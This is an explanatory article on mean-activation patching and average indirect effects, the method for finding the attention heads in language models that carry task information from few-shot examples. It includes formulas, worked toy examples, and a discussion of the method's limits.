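# Finding the attention heads that carry task information: mean-activation patching and indirect effects

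## Attention heads, few-shot prompts and activation patching

Mean-activation patching is a technique for finding the parts of a language model that carry information about which task a prompt sets. It comes from mechanistic interpretability, a field of machine-learning research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) applied the technique to prompts that convey a task only through examples, such as a list of words each followed by its opposite. They found that a compact representation of the task is carried by a small number of attention heads, which are units that move information from one position in a text to another.

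### The residual stream

The models are transformers, which take in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and output a probability for every token that could come next. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vectors and adds the result to them. The running total at each token position is called the residual stream at that position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel, which does no processing of its own but which every layer reads from and adds to.

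A layer contains a set of attention heads and a feed-forward block (also called an MLP). Todd and colleagues write the update that layer $\ell$ makes at the last token position as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + m_\ell + \sum_{j=1}^{J} a_{\ell j}$$

where $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, $m_\ell$ is the output of the feed-forward block, and $a_{\ell j}$ is the output of the $j$-th of the layer's $J$ heads. GPT-J, the six-billion-parameter model on which they did much of their work, has 28 layers of 16 heads, so 448 separate head vectors go into the sum at the last position. The largest model they used, Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, has 5,120.

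The sum over heads needs some justification, because the usual description of a transformer doesn't contain one. In that description each head produces a short vector $r_j$, the layer stacks the short vectors end to end, and a single output matrix multiplies the whole stack. Elhage and colleagues point out that one can cut this matrix into blocks, one for each head, and that the product then splits up:

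$$\begin{bmatrix} W_1 & W_2 & \cdots & W_J \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} r_1 \\ r_2 \\ \vdots \\ r_J \end{bmatrix} = \sum_{j=1}^{J} W_j r_j$$

Each term $W_j r_j$ is one head's output $a_{\ell j}$, a vector in the same space as the residual stream. This decomposition into heads is exact, so an experimenter can replace one head's vector without changing the other terms in that layer's sum.

Later layers, however, respond non-linearly to the residual stream, so changing one head's output also changes what every later layer adds. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a short technical note, argues that researchers often read too much into the stream's additive structure. To find how a swap affects the model's answer, one has to make the swap and run the rest of the model, because adding and subtracting vectors doesn't capture how the later layers respond.

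Todd and colleagues search only the attention heads for task information, even though feed-forward blocks hold much of a model's computation, because only heads move information between token positions. A feed-forward block takes its input from one position and adds its output at the same position. A head computes a vector from the residual stream at each token so far, takes a weighted average of those vectors (the weights are the head's "attention"), and adds a transformed version of the average to the stream at the current token. The model predicts the next token from the residual stream at the last position, so when a prompt conveys its task through examples at earlier positions, any information about them must reach the last position through heads. Feed-forward blocks may still help recognise the task before the information moves, or help carry the task out afterwards, and a search over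 heads will not find them.

Todd and colleagues also checked that the last position holds task information. They ran GPT-J on many prompts made of antonym examples, averaged the residual stream at the last token after layer 12, and added this average to the stream while the model processed a new word with no examples before it. GPT-J then produced the word's antonym 24.3% of the time. The average therefore still pushes the model towards antonyms, even though the particular words in the prompts should largely average out. This experiment doesn't identify which heads put the task information there.

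### A prompt that specifies a task, and one that doesn't

In-context learning is when a model performs a task specified only by the prompt, without any change to its weights. For example, the clean prompt below lists pairs of antonyms but contains no instruction and never mentions opposites, so a model has to infer the rule from the pairs. The corrupted prompt contains the same words with the answers shuffled.

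| Version | Examples | Query | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | good → bad, big → small, early → late | hot → | cold |
| Corrupted | good → late, big → bad, early → small | hot → | cold |

Todd and colleagues used ten pairs per prompt rather than three, and by default marked each input with "Q:" and each answer with "A:" instead of using an arrow. Their antonym data consist of 2,398 word pairs in which both words are single tokens. This is convenient because they measure the probability that the model gives to one particular next token, here "cold".

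The two prompts have the same layout, input words, set of answer words and query. They differ only in which answer word is paired with each input word. When the model gives "cold" a high probability after the clean prompt and a lower one after the corrupted prompt, the difference must come from the pairing.

Shuffling does not remove every clue to the task. Todd and colleagues note an earlier finding that models can guess some tasks from wrong answers, and their own baselines suggest the same. Across six tasks, counting only queries that GPT-J answers correctly after ten correct examples, the model was right 39.1% of the time after shuffled examples, against 5.5% when it saw the query alone. One of the six tasks asks for the capital of a country, and a shuffled list of countries and capitals still shows that every answer is a capital city, even though it hides the rule that links each country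 to its answer. A head that conveys only that the answer is a city will behave much the same way on the correct and shuffled prompts, so swapping its output from one to the other will change little.

### Activation patching

An activation is any value that a network computes on the way from input to output, such as a head's output vector. Activation patching replaces an activation in one run of the model with a value from another run and measures how the output changes. *PatchLens* (2026), an introduction to interpretability techniques for non-experts, gives the example of a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". If copying an activation from the Eiffel Tower run into the Colosseum run shifts the output towards "Paris", that activation was enough, in that setting, to bring about the other answer.

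On the antonym pair, the procedure for a single head goes like this:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and store the head's output at the last token.
2. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and record the probability of "cold".
3. Run the model on the corrupted prompt again, overwrite the head's output at the last token with the stored vector, let all later layers compute as usual, and record the probability of "cold" a second time.

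The effect of patching that head is the difference between the two recorded probabilities. Testing all 448 heads in GPT-J requires running the third step once per head for each corrupted prompt.

An older way to test a component is ablation, which removes the component's contribution, such as by setting it to zero. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain why patching between two prompts gives a more specific answer. While a model processes "The Colosseum is in", its activations encode many facts at once, such as that the text is English, that the subject is a certain landmark, and that the sentence is about a location. Ablation can disturb any of these. With patching, the experimenter selects which fact to vary by choosing the second prompt. "The Louvre is in" varies the landmark, an Italian version of the sentence varies the language, and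 swapping "in the city of" for "in the country of" varies which attribute the model has to recall.

Patching reveals only components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. In the antonym case, a head that helps the model recognise a list of question-and-answer pairs may be essential to in-context learning and still show no effect, because the corrupted prompt is also a list of question-and-answer pairs.

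The direction of patching also affects which heads are found. The steps above copy a clean activation into a corrupted run, which tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying a corrupted activation into a clean run tests whether the original activation was necessary to maintain it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that these are different experiments and use a toy circuit to show it. If the right answer requires two heads working at once, restoring either one alone does nothing, so patching clean into corrupted misses both, while patching corrupted into clean finds both. If either head is enough by itself, patching clean into corrupted finds both, while patching corrupted into clean misses both because the undamaged head still produces the right answer. Todd and colleagues patch clean into corrupted, so their method is good at finding heads that can each do something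 alone but poor at finding heads that work only in combination.

Todd and colleagues also replace the vector stored from one clean prompt with the head's average output over 100 clean prompts for the same task, which is the "mean" in mean-activation patching. They average because a vector from one prompt holds more than the task. It may reflect the particular example words, the query "hot", or even the answer "cold" if the model has already computed it by that layer. A head that transmits the answer would then look like a head that transmits the task.

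### Where the indirect effect comes from

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) classes activation patching as a variant of causal mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a cause's influence passes through an intermediate variable. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, gives a medical example. A drug causes headaches as a side effect, patients with headaches tend to take aspirin, and aspirin also affects the disease. The drug is the treatment, aspirin is the mediator, and recovery is the outcome.

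The direct effect of the drug is fairly easy to define: hold aspirin fixed and change the drug. The indirect effect is awkward, because no variable that one could hold fixed would switch off the direct route and leave the route through aspirin open. According to Pearl, researchers had considered the notion to have no operational meaning for this reason. Pearl's solution is to withhold the drug and give each patient the amount of aspirin that he or she *would have taken* on the drug. Any improvement must then come through the aspirin. With $a$ for treatment, $a'$ for no treatment, $M(a)$ for the aspirin a patient takes when treated, and $Y$ for the outcome, the natural indirect effect is

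$$\text{NIE} = \mathbb{E}\big[\,Y(a', M(a))\,\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\,Y(a')\,\big]$$

This quantity is very hard to measure in medicine, because finding out how much aspirin an untreated patient would take under treatment requires treating them, which means they are no longer untreated.

Researchers can run a language model on the same text repeatedly, with and without a change. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, did this to study gender bias in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. In their example, GPT-2 assigns a probability of about 3.1% to "he" and 22.4% to "she" after "The nurse said that", a ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raises the ratio to about 13.1. The change of word is the treatment and the ratio is the outcome. To measure the indirect effect of a single neuron, Vig and colleagues keep "nurse" in the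 sentence but set the neuron to the value it takes when the sentence has "man".

Vig and colleagues ran a similar test on attention heads, using sentences with an ambiguous pronoun, and found the effect concentrated in very few of them. In the smallest standard GPT-2, intervening on 10 heads matched the effect of intervening on all 144. This is encouraging for anyone looking for a few important heads, although they changed the attention weights, which determine *where* a head takes its information from, rather than the vector that the head adds to the residual stream.

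Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, brought the idea closer to its present form. They asked where a model recalls facts, such as that the Space Needle is in Seattle. They ran the model once normally, once with random noise added to the vectors for "Space Needle", and once with the same noise but one internal state restored to its value from the normal run. The indirect effect of that state is the probability of "Seattle" in the third run minus its probability in the second. On average, across 1,000 facts in a 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points, and restoring the single most influential state, at layer 15 on the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, feed-forward blocks had a peak effect of 6.6 points, compared with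 1.6 for attention. Attention was more important at the last token of the prompt, where information from earlier positions has to arrive.

Todd and colleagues adapted this experiment by shuffling the answers in the prompt instead of adding noise, because noise on a name would not hide a task that ten examples convey. Heimersheim and Nanda report that with slightly less noise than Meng and colleagues used, the model can still recover the right completion. Todd and colleagues used one head's output at the last token as the mediator, and replaced it with its average over clean prompts.

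In Pearl's terms, the treatment is now a set of correctly paired examples, the mediator is a head's output, and the outcome is the probability of the right answer. The corrupted prompt withholds the treatment. The inserted vector corresponds to the aspirin, except that every patient receives the average dose taken under treatment instead of their own. Patching clean activations into a corrupted prompt matches Pearl's original definition, although most current work on importance uses the opposite direction, as Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) observe in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*.

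This kind of experiment is a form of localisation, which *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) defines as finding which parts of a network matter for a behaviour, leaving aside what those parts compute. For in-context learning, the aim is to find the heads whose usual output for a task, when patched in, makes the model do that task even though the prompt does not specify it.

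## How a head's average indirect effect is computed

Todd and colleagues rank a model's heads by repeating the single-head patching experiment for every head, over many prompts and tasks. A head's average indirect effect (AIE) is the average rise in the right answer's probability when patching replaces only that head's output with its clean-prompt output.

### The procedure

With the numbers that they used for GPT-J, the steps are:

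1. Choose the tasks. Keep a task only if the model, given ten examples, scores better than it would by always giving the most common answer. In GPT-J, 18 tasks passed.
2. For each task, collect 100 clean prompts with ten correct examples and a query. Use only prompts after which the model ranks the right answer highest.
3. Run the model on the clean prompts, record every head's output at the last token, and average each head's outputs separately for each task.
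4. For each task, make 25 corrupted prompts by shuffling the answers. Run the model on each and record the probability of the right answer.
5. Take one corrupted prompt and one head. Run the model again with that head's last-token output replaced by its mean for the task, and record how much the probability of the right answer changes. Do this for every combination of head and corrupted prompt.
6. For each head, average the changes over the 25 prompts of a task, then over the tasks. Sort the heads from highest to lowest.

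When the right answer is longer than one token, "probability of the right answer" means the probability of its first token.

In symbols, let $p_1^t, \dots, p_n^t$ be the clean prompts for task $t$ (100 of them here), and $a_{\ell j}(p)$ the last-token output of head $j$ in layer $\ell$ when the model processes prompt $p$. The mean in step 3 is

$$\bar{a}_{\ell j}^{\,t} = \frac{a_{\ell j}(p_1^t) + a_{\ell j}(p_2^t) + \dots + a_{\ell j}(p_n^t)}{n}$$

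Let $f(p)[y]$ be the probability that the model gives to token $y$ after prompt $p$, and let a tilde mark a corrupted prompt. The change in step 5 is the causal indirect effect (CIE) of the head on the corrupted prompt $\tilde{p}_i^t$, whose right answer is $y_{iq}$:

$$\text{CIE}(a_{\ell j} \mid \tilde{p}_i^t) = f\big(\tilde{p}_i^t \mid a_{\ell j} := \bar{a}_{\ell j}^{\,t}\big)[y_{iq}] - f(\tilde{p}_i^t)[y_{iq}]$$

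The sign $:=$ stands for the replacement. Step 6 averages twice. If task $t$ has $m$ corrupted prompts (25 here), the head's average effect on that task is

$$E_t(a_{\ell j}) = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \text{CIE}(a_{\ell j} \mid \tilde{p}_i^t)$$

and its final score over $K$ tasks (18 for GPT-J) is

$$\text{AIE}(a_{\ell j}) = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{t=1}^{K} E_t(a_{\ell j})$$

Each head has a separate mean for every task, so the experimenter inserts its antonym mean into antonym prompts and its translation mean into translation prompts. The clean prompts don't have to share any words with the corrupted prompt that receives the mean. Todd and colleagues' poster summarising the method, for example, shows a clean prompt that asks for the opposite of "common" and a shuffled one that asks for the opposite of "fast".

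Because the CIE is a difference between two probabilities, it depends on the probability that the model gives the correct answer in the corrupted run before patching. If a model already gives "Paris" a probability of 0.90 after a shuffled list of capitals, no head can score more than 0.10 on that prompt, however important it is to the task. A head that raises an answer's probability from 0.001 to 0.01 scores only 0.009, even though it makes the answer ten times as likely. Tasks where the corrupted-run probability is between these extremes have the most influence on the ranking.

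### A worked example with invented numbers

This example uses a model with three heads, A, B and C, and two tasks with two corrupted prompts each. The figures are invented. The table shows the probability of the right answer without any patch, then with each head patched in turn.

| Task | Query and right answer | No patch | A patched | B patched | C patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | hot → cold | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
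| Antonyms | wet → dry | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Capitals | France → Paris | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Capitals | Japan → Tokyo | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.22 |

Head A's CIE on the first prompt is 0.16 − 0.10 = 0.06, and on the second 0.10 − 0.06 = 0.04, so its average for antonyms is 0.05. The same subtraction and averaging for the other cases gives:

| Head | Average CIE, antonyms | Average CIE, capitals | AIE | Rank |
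|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.045 | 1 |
| B | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.035 | 2 |
| C | −0.02 | −0.01 | −0.015 | 3 |

Head B has the largest effect on capitals but none on antonyms, so it ranks second by AIE, behind a head with a moderate effect on both. An experimenter who kept only the top head would discard the best head for capitals. Ranking by AIE therefore favours heads that work across tasks, which suits a search for a general mechanism but can mislead anyone interested in one task.

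An average over tasks describes GPT-J fairly well, but Llama 3.1 8B rather less well. Todd and colleagues broke the scores down by task and found that much the same heads stood out for each task in GPT-J. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern in GPT-J, but in Llama 3.1 8B, a later model from Meta, the heads with large effects varied from task to task.

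Head C lowers the probability of the right answer, so it is missing from a list of the highest-scoring heads, even though its output matters to the task. Such heads exist in real models. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) sorts task-sensitive heads into those that support the demonstrated answer and those that suppress it.

### The number of runs

Step 5 takes nearly all of the computing because each patched run tests only one head, while a single clean run yields the outputs of all 448 heads in GPT-J. Testing every head on 25 corrupted prompts for each of 18 tasks takes 201,600 patched runs. The other steps need about 2,250 runs, with 1,800 on clean prompts and 450 on corrupted prompts without a patch, plus runs for any clean prompts that the filter discards.

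The number of patched runs grows in proportion to the number of heads, and each run takes more compute in a larger model. With 25 corrupted prompts, one task takes 11,200 patched runs in GPT-J and 128,000 in Llama 2 70B. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, computed the same score in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They describe using 37 tasks and 100 prompts per task, which comes to about 3.8 million patched runs for a model with 1,024 heads, the number in their largest models.

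A patched run can take much less computation than an ordinary one, though. The patch changes only the last token position, and in these models no position takes information from a later one. The patch therefore doesn't affect anything the model computed for the earlier tokens, or for the last token before the patched layer. A program that stores those values has to recompute only the last token, from the patched layer onwards. Some researchers avoid patched runs entirely by estimating their results from gradients, as *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) does.

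### Why the inserted vector is a mean

One could save step 3 by storing a head's output from a single clean prompt and inserting that. To see what would go wrong, write the head's output on clean prompt $i$ of one task as

$$a_i = \tau + \varepsilon_i$$

where $\tau$ is the head's average output over all the prompts that one could draw for the task, and $\varepsilon_i$ is whatever is particular to prompt $i$. The mean over $n$ prompts is then

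$$\bar{a} = \tau + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \varepsilon_i$$

The parts specific to each prompt point in different directions and largely cancel in the average. If the $n$ prompts are independent draws, the typical size of what remains is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so it is a tenth as large with 100 prompts as with one.

Any trace of the query or its answer belongs to $\varepsilon_i$. Such traces can make a head that transmits the answer look like one that transmits the task. They can also lower the score of a head that does carry the task. For example, inserting its output from a "hot" prompt into one that asks for the opposite of "fast" could push the model towards "cold" and away from "slow". Averaging over 100 prompts with different queries removes most of both errors, because the mean contains very little of any one answer.

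There is some evidence that head outputs break up roughly like this. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, studied the summed output of the high-scoring heads on each prompt, without averaging over prompts. For each example in turn, they blocked attention so that the last token could draw on only that example and the query, and recorded the heads' summed output. In Google's Gemma 2 2B, a weighted sum of these one-example vectors closely matched the vector from the full prompt, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925 (1 means the vectors point in the same direction). Adding this weighted sum to the residual stream of a prompt with no examples recovered most of the full-prompt vector's effect on accuracy.

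A prompt's vector is a kind of average over its examples, so it depends on which examples the prompt contains. Wang and colleagues also found that when some examples fit more than one rule, the heads attend more to the examples that fit only one. Averaging over many prompts evens out these differences. However, their result is about the summed output of several heads, and doesn't establish that each head's output divides as neatly among the examples.

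$\tau$ is an average over prompts for a task, so it contains everything those prompts have in common, including the "Q:" and "A:" labels, the number of examples, the language, and the kind of word that serves as an answer.

 

Most of this is harmless because the corrupted prompts have the same layout, so the patch replaces layout information with equivalent information. But if the clean prompts share an unintended feature, averaging over more of them won't remove it.

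The forum post *The imposters among us: function vectors that ace every check* gives an example from Llama 3.2 3B, where the task was to move a month forward by a fixed number of places, such as from March to June. The experimenters summed the mean outputs of the relevant heads, once for each half of their prompts. When the prompts drew on all twelve months, the two sums had a cosine similarity of 0.98, so the prompt-specific parts had mostly cancelled. When the prompts drew on only four months, September to December, the similarity rose above 0.99. But with the vector from those four months, the model gave a neighbour of the queried month 95% of the time, whatever shift the examples had demonstrated. A stable mean is therefore evidence that the sample was large enough, but not that what remains after averaging represents the intended task.

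### Patching the mean versus averaging single patches

Inserting the 100 clean outputs one at a time and averaging the 100 effects would also deal with prompt-specific noise, but it can give a different score. For one corrupted prompt, let $g(a)$ be the probability of the right answer when the head's output is set to $a$. Patching the mean gives $g(\bar{a})$, while averaging the single patches gives the average of $g(a_i)$. The two are equal whenever $g$ is linear, but the layers after the patch and the final conversion of scores into probabilities are not linear.

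As a toy case, suppose only one number in the head's output, $a$, matters, and it is 0 on half of the clean prompts and 4 on the other half. Let the probability of the right answer be $1/(1+e^{-(a-4)})$, an S-shaped curve that is close to 0 at $a = 0$.

- The single patches give 0.018 and 0.500, which average 0.259.
- The mean output is 2, and patching it gives 0.119.

Here the mean patch gives less than half of the average of the single patches. Move the curve so that it starts at one half, $1/(1+e^{-a})$, and the order reverses: the single patches average 0.741 and the mean patch gives 0.881. In general, for small variations,

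$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g(a_i) - g(\bar{a}) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}(H\Sigma)$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the head's outputs over the clean prompts and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $g$ at the mean. The gap grows with how much the head's output varies and with how sharply the response curves in the directions of that variation. A head with nearly the same output on every clean prompt gets nearly the same score either way.

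Averaging the effects of patches from single prompts would take 100 times as many runs as using the mean patch, about 20 million for GPT-J, and each inserted vector would contain information about its own prompt's words and answer. The mean patch tests only whether the part of a head's output that stays constant across prompts is enough to help.

The average indirect effect can miss a head whose task signal depends on the query. One of Todd and colleagues' tasks is to give the next item in a sequence, and its items include weekdays, months, letters and numbers. A head might output one vector, meaning roughly "next in the calendar", when the query is a month, and an unrelated vector when it is a letter. The mean blends the two and may not work well for either. In the extreme case, the head helps by outputting $+u$ for half of the queries and $-u$ for the other half, so the mean is zero. The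 patch also deletes whatever the head was outputting on the corrupted prompt, including anything useful about the query, so a head that is essential to the task could still score zero or below.

### What the design excludes

Patching only at the last token misses what heads do earlier in the prompt. Wang and colleagues build on a finding that models process example prompts in two stages. In the lower layers, the tokens of each example take in information from the examples before it. Heads in the middle layers then gather the examples' information at the last token. The average indirect effect doesn't capture the contribution of a head that works only in the first stage, because the experimenter never patches its output at the example tokens. The top heads in GPT-J look like second-stage heads because, from the last token, they attend most strongly to the examples' answer words.

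The restriction to heads has the consequence already described for feed-forward blocks, whose part in recognising or carrying out the task gets no score.

Scoring only the first token of the answer makes the measurement simpler but less precise. For the capital of South Africa, GPT-J's first token is " Pret", the start of "Pretoria". Other words can begin with the same token, and there may be more than one good translation of a word. Todd and colleagues' data translate "advertisement" into French as "publicité", but "annonce" is also correct. When they added the summed output of the top heads for English-to-French translation to GPT-J's residual stream, the token "ann" gained more than "pub" did. A head that pushed the model towards "annonce" could therefore have a negative CIE even though it helped the model translate.

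Todd and colleagues computed the AIE only on tasks that the model can do. If ten correct examples don't get the model to perform a task, its heads' outputs on those examples probably don't contain a usable representation of the task, and their mean would be of little use. They filtered individual prompts for the same reason. The ranking therefore describes only successful in-context learning and can't show why a model fails at a task. They also limited the AIE to what they call abstractive tasks, whose answers do not appear in the prompt. They didn't use tasks such as picking the fruit out of a list of animals for the ranking, although they later tested the selected heads on such tasks.

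*Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) uses the same formulas with different prompts. It averages over 21 datasets of 50 prompts each, which cover seven relations in three formats, including multiple choice and a second language. Its AIE therefore favours heads that work across formats as well as tasks.

### The size of the scores and the position of the heads

The highest AIE that Todd and colleagues found for a head in GPT-J is about 0.053, which means that patching that head alone raises the probability of the right answer by about five percentage points on average.

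| Model | Heads | Highest AIE |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6B) | 448 | about 0.053 |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 1,024 | about 0.047 |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 5,120 | about 0.037 |

The highest score falls as the number of heads grows, but far more slowly than it would if every model had the same total effect spread evenly over its heads. Llama 2 70B has five times as many heads as the 7B model, but its highest score is only about a fifth lower. The comparison is slightly inexact because each model's average covers the tasks that model can do, and these may differ.

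In the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models that Opiełka and colleagues tested, the distribution of AIE scores peaks at zero and has a long positive tail, so only a few heads have a measurable effect. The top of the ranking is therefore much more reliable than the middle. If a head's CIE typically varied by 0.1 from one prompt to the next, an average over 450 independent prompts would have a standard error of about 0.005. That is small compared with an AIE of 0.053, but large enough to change the order of heads whose true effects are near zero.

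The high-scoring heads tend to lie around the middle of the network. In GPT-J, the top ten cluster in the early-middle layers, although one is in layer 24 of 28. In GPT-NeoX, a 20-billion-parameter model with 44 layers, they cluster between layers 10 and 20, and in the Llama 2 models they lie nearer the centre. Yin and Steinhardt found that the top 2% of heads were slightly deeper in the network than induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it.

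A middle position makes sense for a head that passes on task information, because it has to come after the layers that process the examples and before the layers that apply the task to the query. Todd and colleagues found that adding the top heads' summed output to the residual stream works well in the early and middle layers, but that the effect drops sharply about two thirds of the way through the network. The head in layer 24 of GPT-J lies beyond that point, so it may raise the answer's probability more directly, such as by favouring a whole class of answer words.

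However, the position of the high-scoring heads can change with the tasks or prompts used, even in the same model. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) ranked the heads of GPT-J and the more recent Qwen3-4B on negation tasks, inserting the mean activations into prompts with no examples rather than prompts with shuffled examples. The high scores ran from the middle layers to the late ones, deeper than the cluster Todd and colleagues found in GPT-J. Because both the tasks and the prompts differed, the result doesn't show which change moved the scores.

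## What a high indirect effect shows about a head

A high AIE shows that a head's usual output for a task, patched alone into a prompt that doesn't set the task, makes the right answer more likely. It is tempting to conclude more than this, but each further claim needs its own experiment:

- The answer needs the head. To test this, one has to remove the head's contribution while the model is doing the task, as Yin and Steinhardt later did with function-vector heads.
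- The head acts on the output directly. To test this, one has to stop later layers from responding to the patch.
- The head stores the task. To test this, one has to find out what its output contains, and a rise in one answer's probability leaves that open.

Even "the head restores the answer" is a matter of degree, since the top head in GPT-J adds only about five percentage points.

### Two toy circuits

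Suppose heads A and B each output 1 on a clean prompt and 0 on a corrupted one, and a later unit combines their outputs into a score for the right answer. In one circuit, the score is 1 if either head outputs 1, and in the other, only if both do.

| Run | A | B | Score if either head is enough | Score if both are needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted, A restored | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
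| Clean | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Clean, A removed | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Restoring one head affects the output only in the first circuit, and removing one affects it only in the second. A head with an AIE of zero may therefore be essential, while the model may work without a head that has a high AIE.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, call these arrangements OR and AND gates. They add a third, the ADDER, in which each input contributes its own share. Both tests detect the inputs to an ADDER. Chen and colleagues therefore ran both tests on the connections inside GPT-2 small and classified those found only by breaking a clean run as AND, those found only by restoring a corrupted run as OR, and those found by both as ADDER.

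The main task was indirect object identification, in which the model is given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". The sorting of connections into OR, AND and ADDER was then checked by cutting one or two connections into the same component. Cutting one OR connection changed little, cutting one AND connection did about as much damage as cutting two, and cutting two ADDER connections did much more damage than cutting one. OR connections came almost exclusively from components that do the same job, while AND connections usually joined components that do different jobs. So the toy circuits have counterparts in a real model, but it remains unclear how common each kind is, because the proportions changed with the search method.

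Restoring also credits a component with work done before it. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a toy model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the two words together. Patching the neuron's clean value into a run on random words restores "Prize", because that value already reflects both words. Patching the head's output alone does nothing, since "Peace" is still missing. A high-scoring head in GPT-J could likewise be passing on a result that earlier layers worked out, which is one reason not to infer that the task is stored there. (Conversely, a head's output can encode the task and have no measurable effect on the answer.)

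### Which value goes into which run

Several common methods overwrite a head's output and differ only in the value they insert and the run that receives it.

| Method | Inserted value | Run that receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-activation patching | The head's mean over clean prompts for one task | Corrupted |
| Patching from a single prompt | The head's output on one clean prompt | Corrupted |
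| Mean ablation | The head's mean over some reference set of prompts | Clean |
| Zero ablation | Zeros | Clean |

The first two are meant to restore the answer, and the last two to disrupt it. Mean-activation patching and mean ablation are easy to confuse because both insert an average. What mean ablation removes depends on the reference set used to compute that average. If the set contains only clean antonym prompts, the average still carries what the head usually outputs for antonyms, so the ablation removes only what was particular to the current prompt. Removing the task information as well requires a reference set that mixes tasks or consists of corrupted prompts.

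Zero looks like a neutral value but often isn't. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, give a formula for how strongly an ablation pushes. They asked four models of seven to nine billion parameters whether statements were true or false, and paired each true statement with a false one that differed in a single detail. Let a neuron have activation $a$ on one statement and $a'$ on its partner, with midpoint $m$. Setting the neuron to a value $v$ gives the dose

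$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{a' - a}$$

A dose of +1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives it the partner's value. Suppose the neuron's activation is 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one, so $m = 2$. Setting it to zero on the true statement gives a dose of −2, which overshoots the partner's value. Setting it to zero on the false statement gives +2, which strengthens the signal the experimenter meant to remove. Mean ablation gives a dose near 0 on average, but the dose can be large when the two activations in a pair are close, because calculating it involves dividing by their small difference.

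### Direct and total effects

The AIE is called indirect because it measures the prompt's effect on the answer through the head. But it includes both the head's direct contribution to the output and the head's effects through later layers. In that sense, it measures the head's total effect.

Total and direct effects can differ greatly. Suppose head A outputs 1 on clean prompts and 0 on corrupted ones, and adds its output directly to the right answer's score. A later component reads A's output and adds −0.6 times that value to the same score. Restoring A's clean output then raises the score by only 0.4, although A's direct effect is 1. If A instead adds nothing directly and the later component adds twice A's output, the direct effect is 0 and the total effect is 2. A ranking by total effect would put the second version of A far above the first.

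Path patching separates these routes. To measure a head's direct effect:

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and store the output of every component in the later layers.
2. Run it again with the head's clean mean inserted, but hold all of those later components at their stored outputs.
3. Record how much the right answer's score changes.

Only the head's own contribution can have caused the change. An experimenter can isolate the route through one later head by giving the patched value to that head alone and passing its new output on. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues generalise this by giving each component that reads a value its own copy, so that an experimenter can alter one copy without changing the others.

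One test of the standard explanation of induction heads used a small model with two layers of attention and no feed-forward blocks. The explanation is that an earlier head marks each token with the token before it, and the induction head uses these marks to find what followed the current token last time. The test kept the paths named in the explanation intact and replaced what the induction heads received along all other paths with values from unrelated text. The intact paths explained 28.2% of the induction heads' effect, on a scale where 100% means the same loss as the original model on every example. Adding paths through other first-layer heads raised this to 48.6%. About half of the effect was still unexplained, even though induction heads are one of the best-understood kinds of head.

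Direct logit attribution estimates a head's direct effect with less computation because it needs no patched runs. It calculates how much the head's output vector contributes to the right answer's logit, usually minus its contribution to a wrong answer's logit. A logit is the score a model gives a token before converting scores to probabilities. Ahmad and colleagues note that the method is less reliable further from the end of the network, which is a drawback here because the heads with the highest AIE tend to be near the middle.

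### Probability or logit difference

The AIE measures changes in probability, so it treats heads that help and heads that hinder unequally. The table shows the effect of a patch that adds 2 to the right answer's logit, or subtracts 2, and leaves all other logits unchanged.

| Probability before the patch | Change when the logit rises by 2 | Change when the logit falls by 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | +0.6 points | −0.1 points |
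| 0.03 | +15.6 points | −2.6 points |
| 0.30 | +46.0 points | −24.5 points |
| 0.90 | +8.5 points | −35.1 points |

When the right answer starts at a probability of 0.03, a helpful head appears six times as important as a harmful head that pushes equally hard in the other direction. Shuffled examples often leave the right answer unlikely, so the AIE is poorly suited to finding heads that make that answer less likely.

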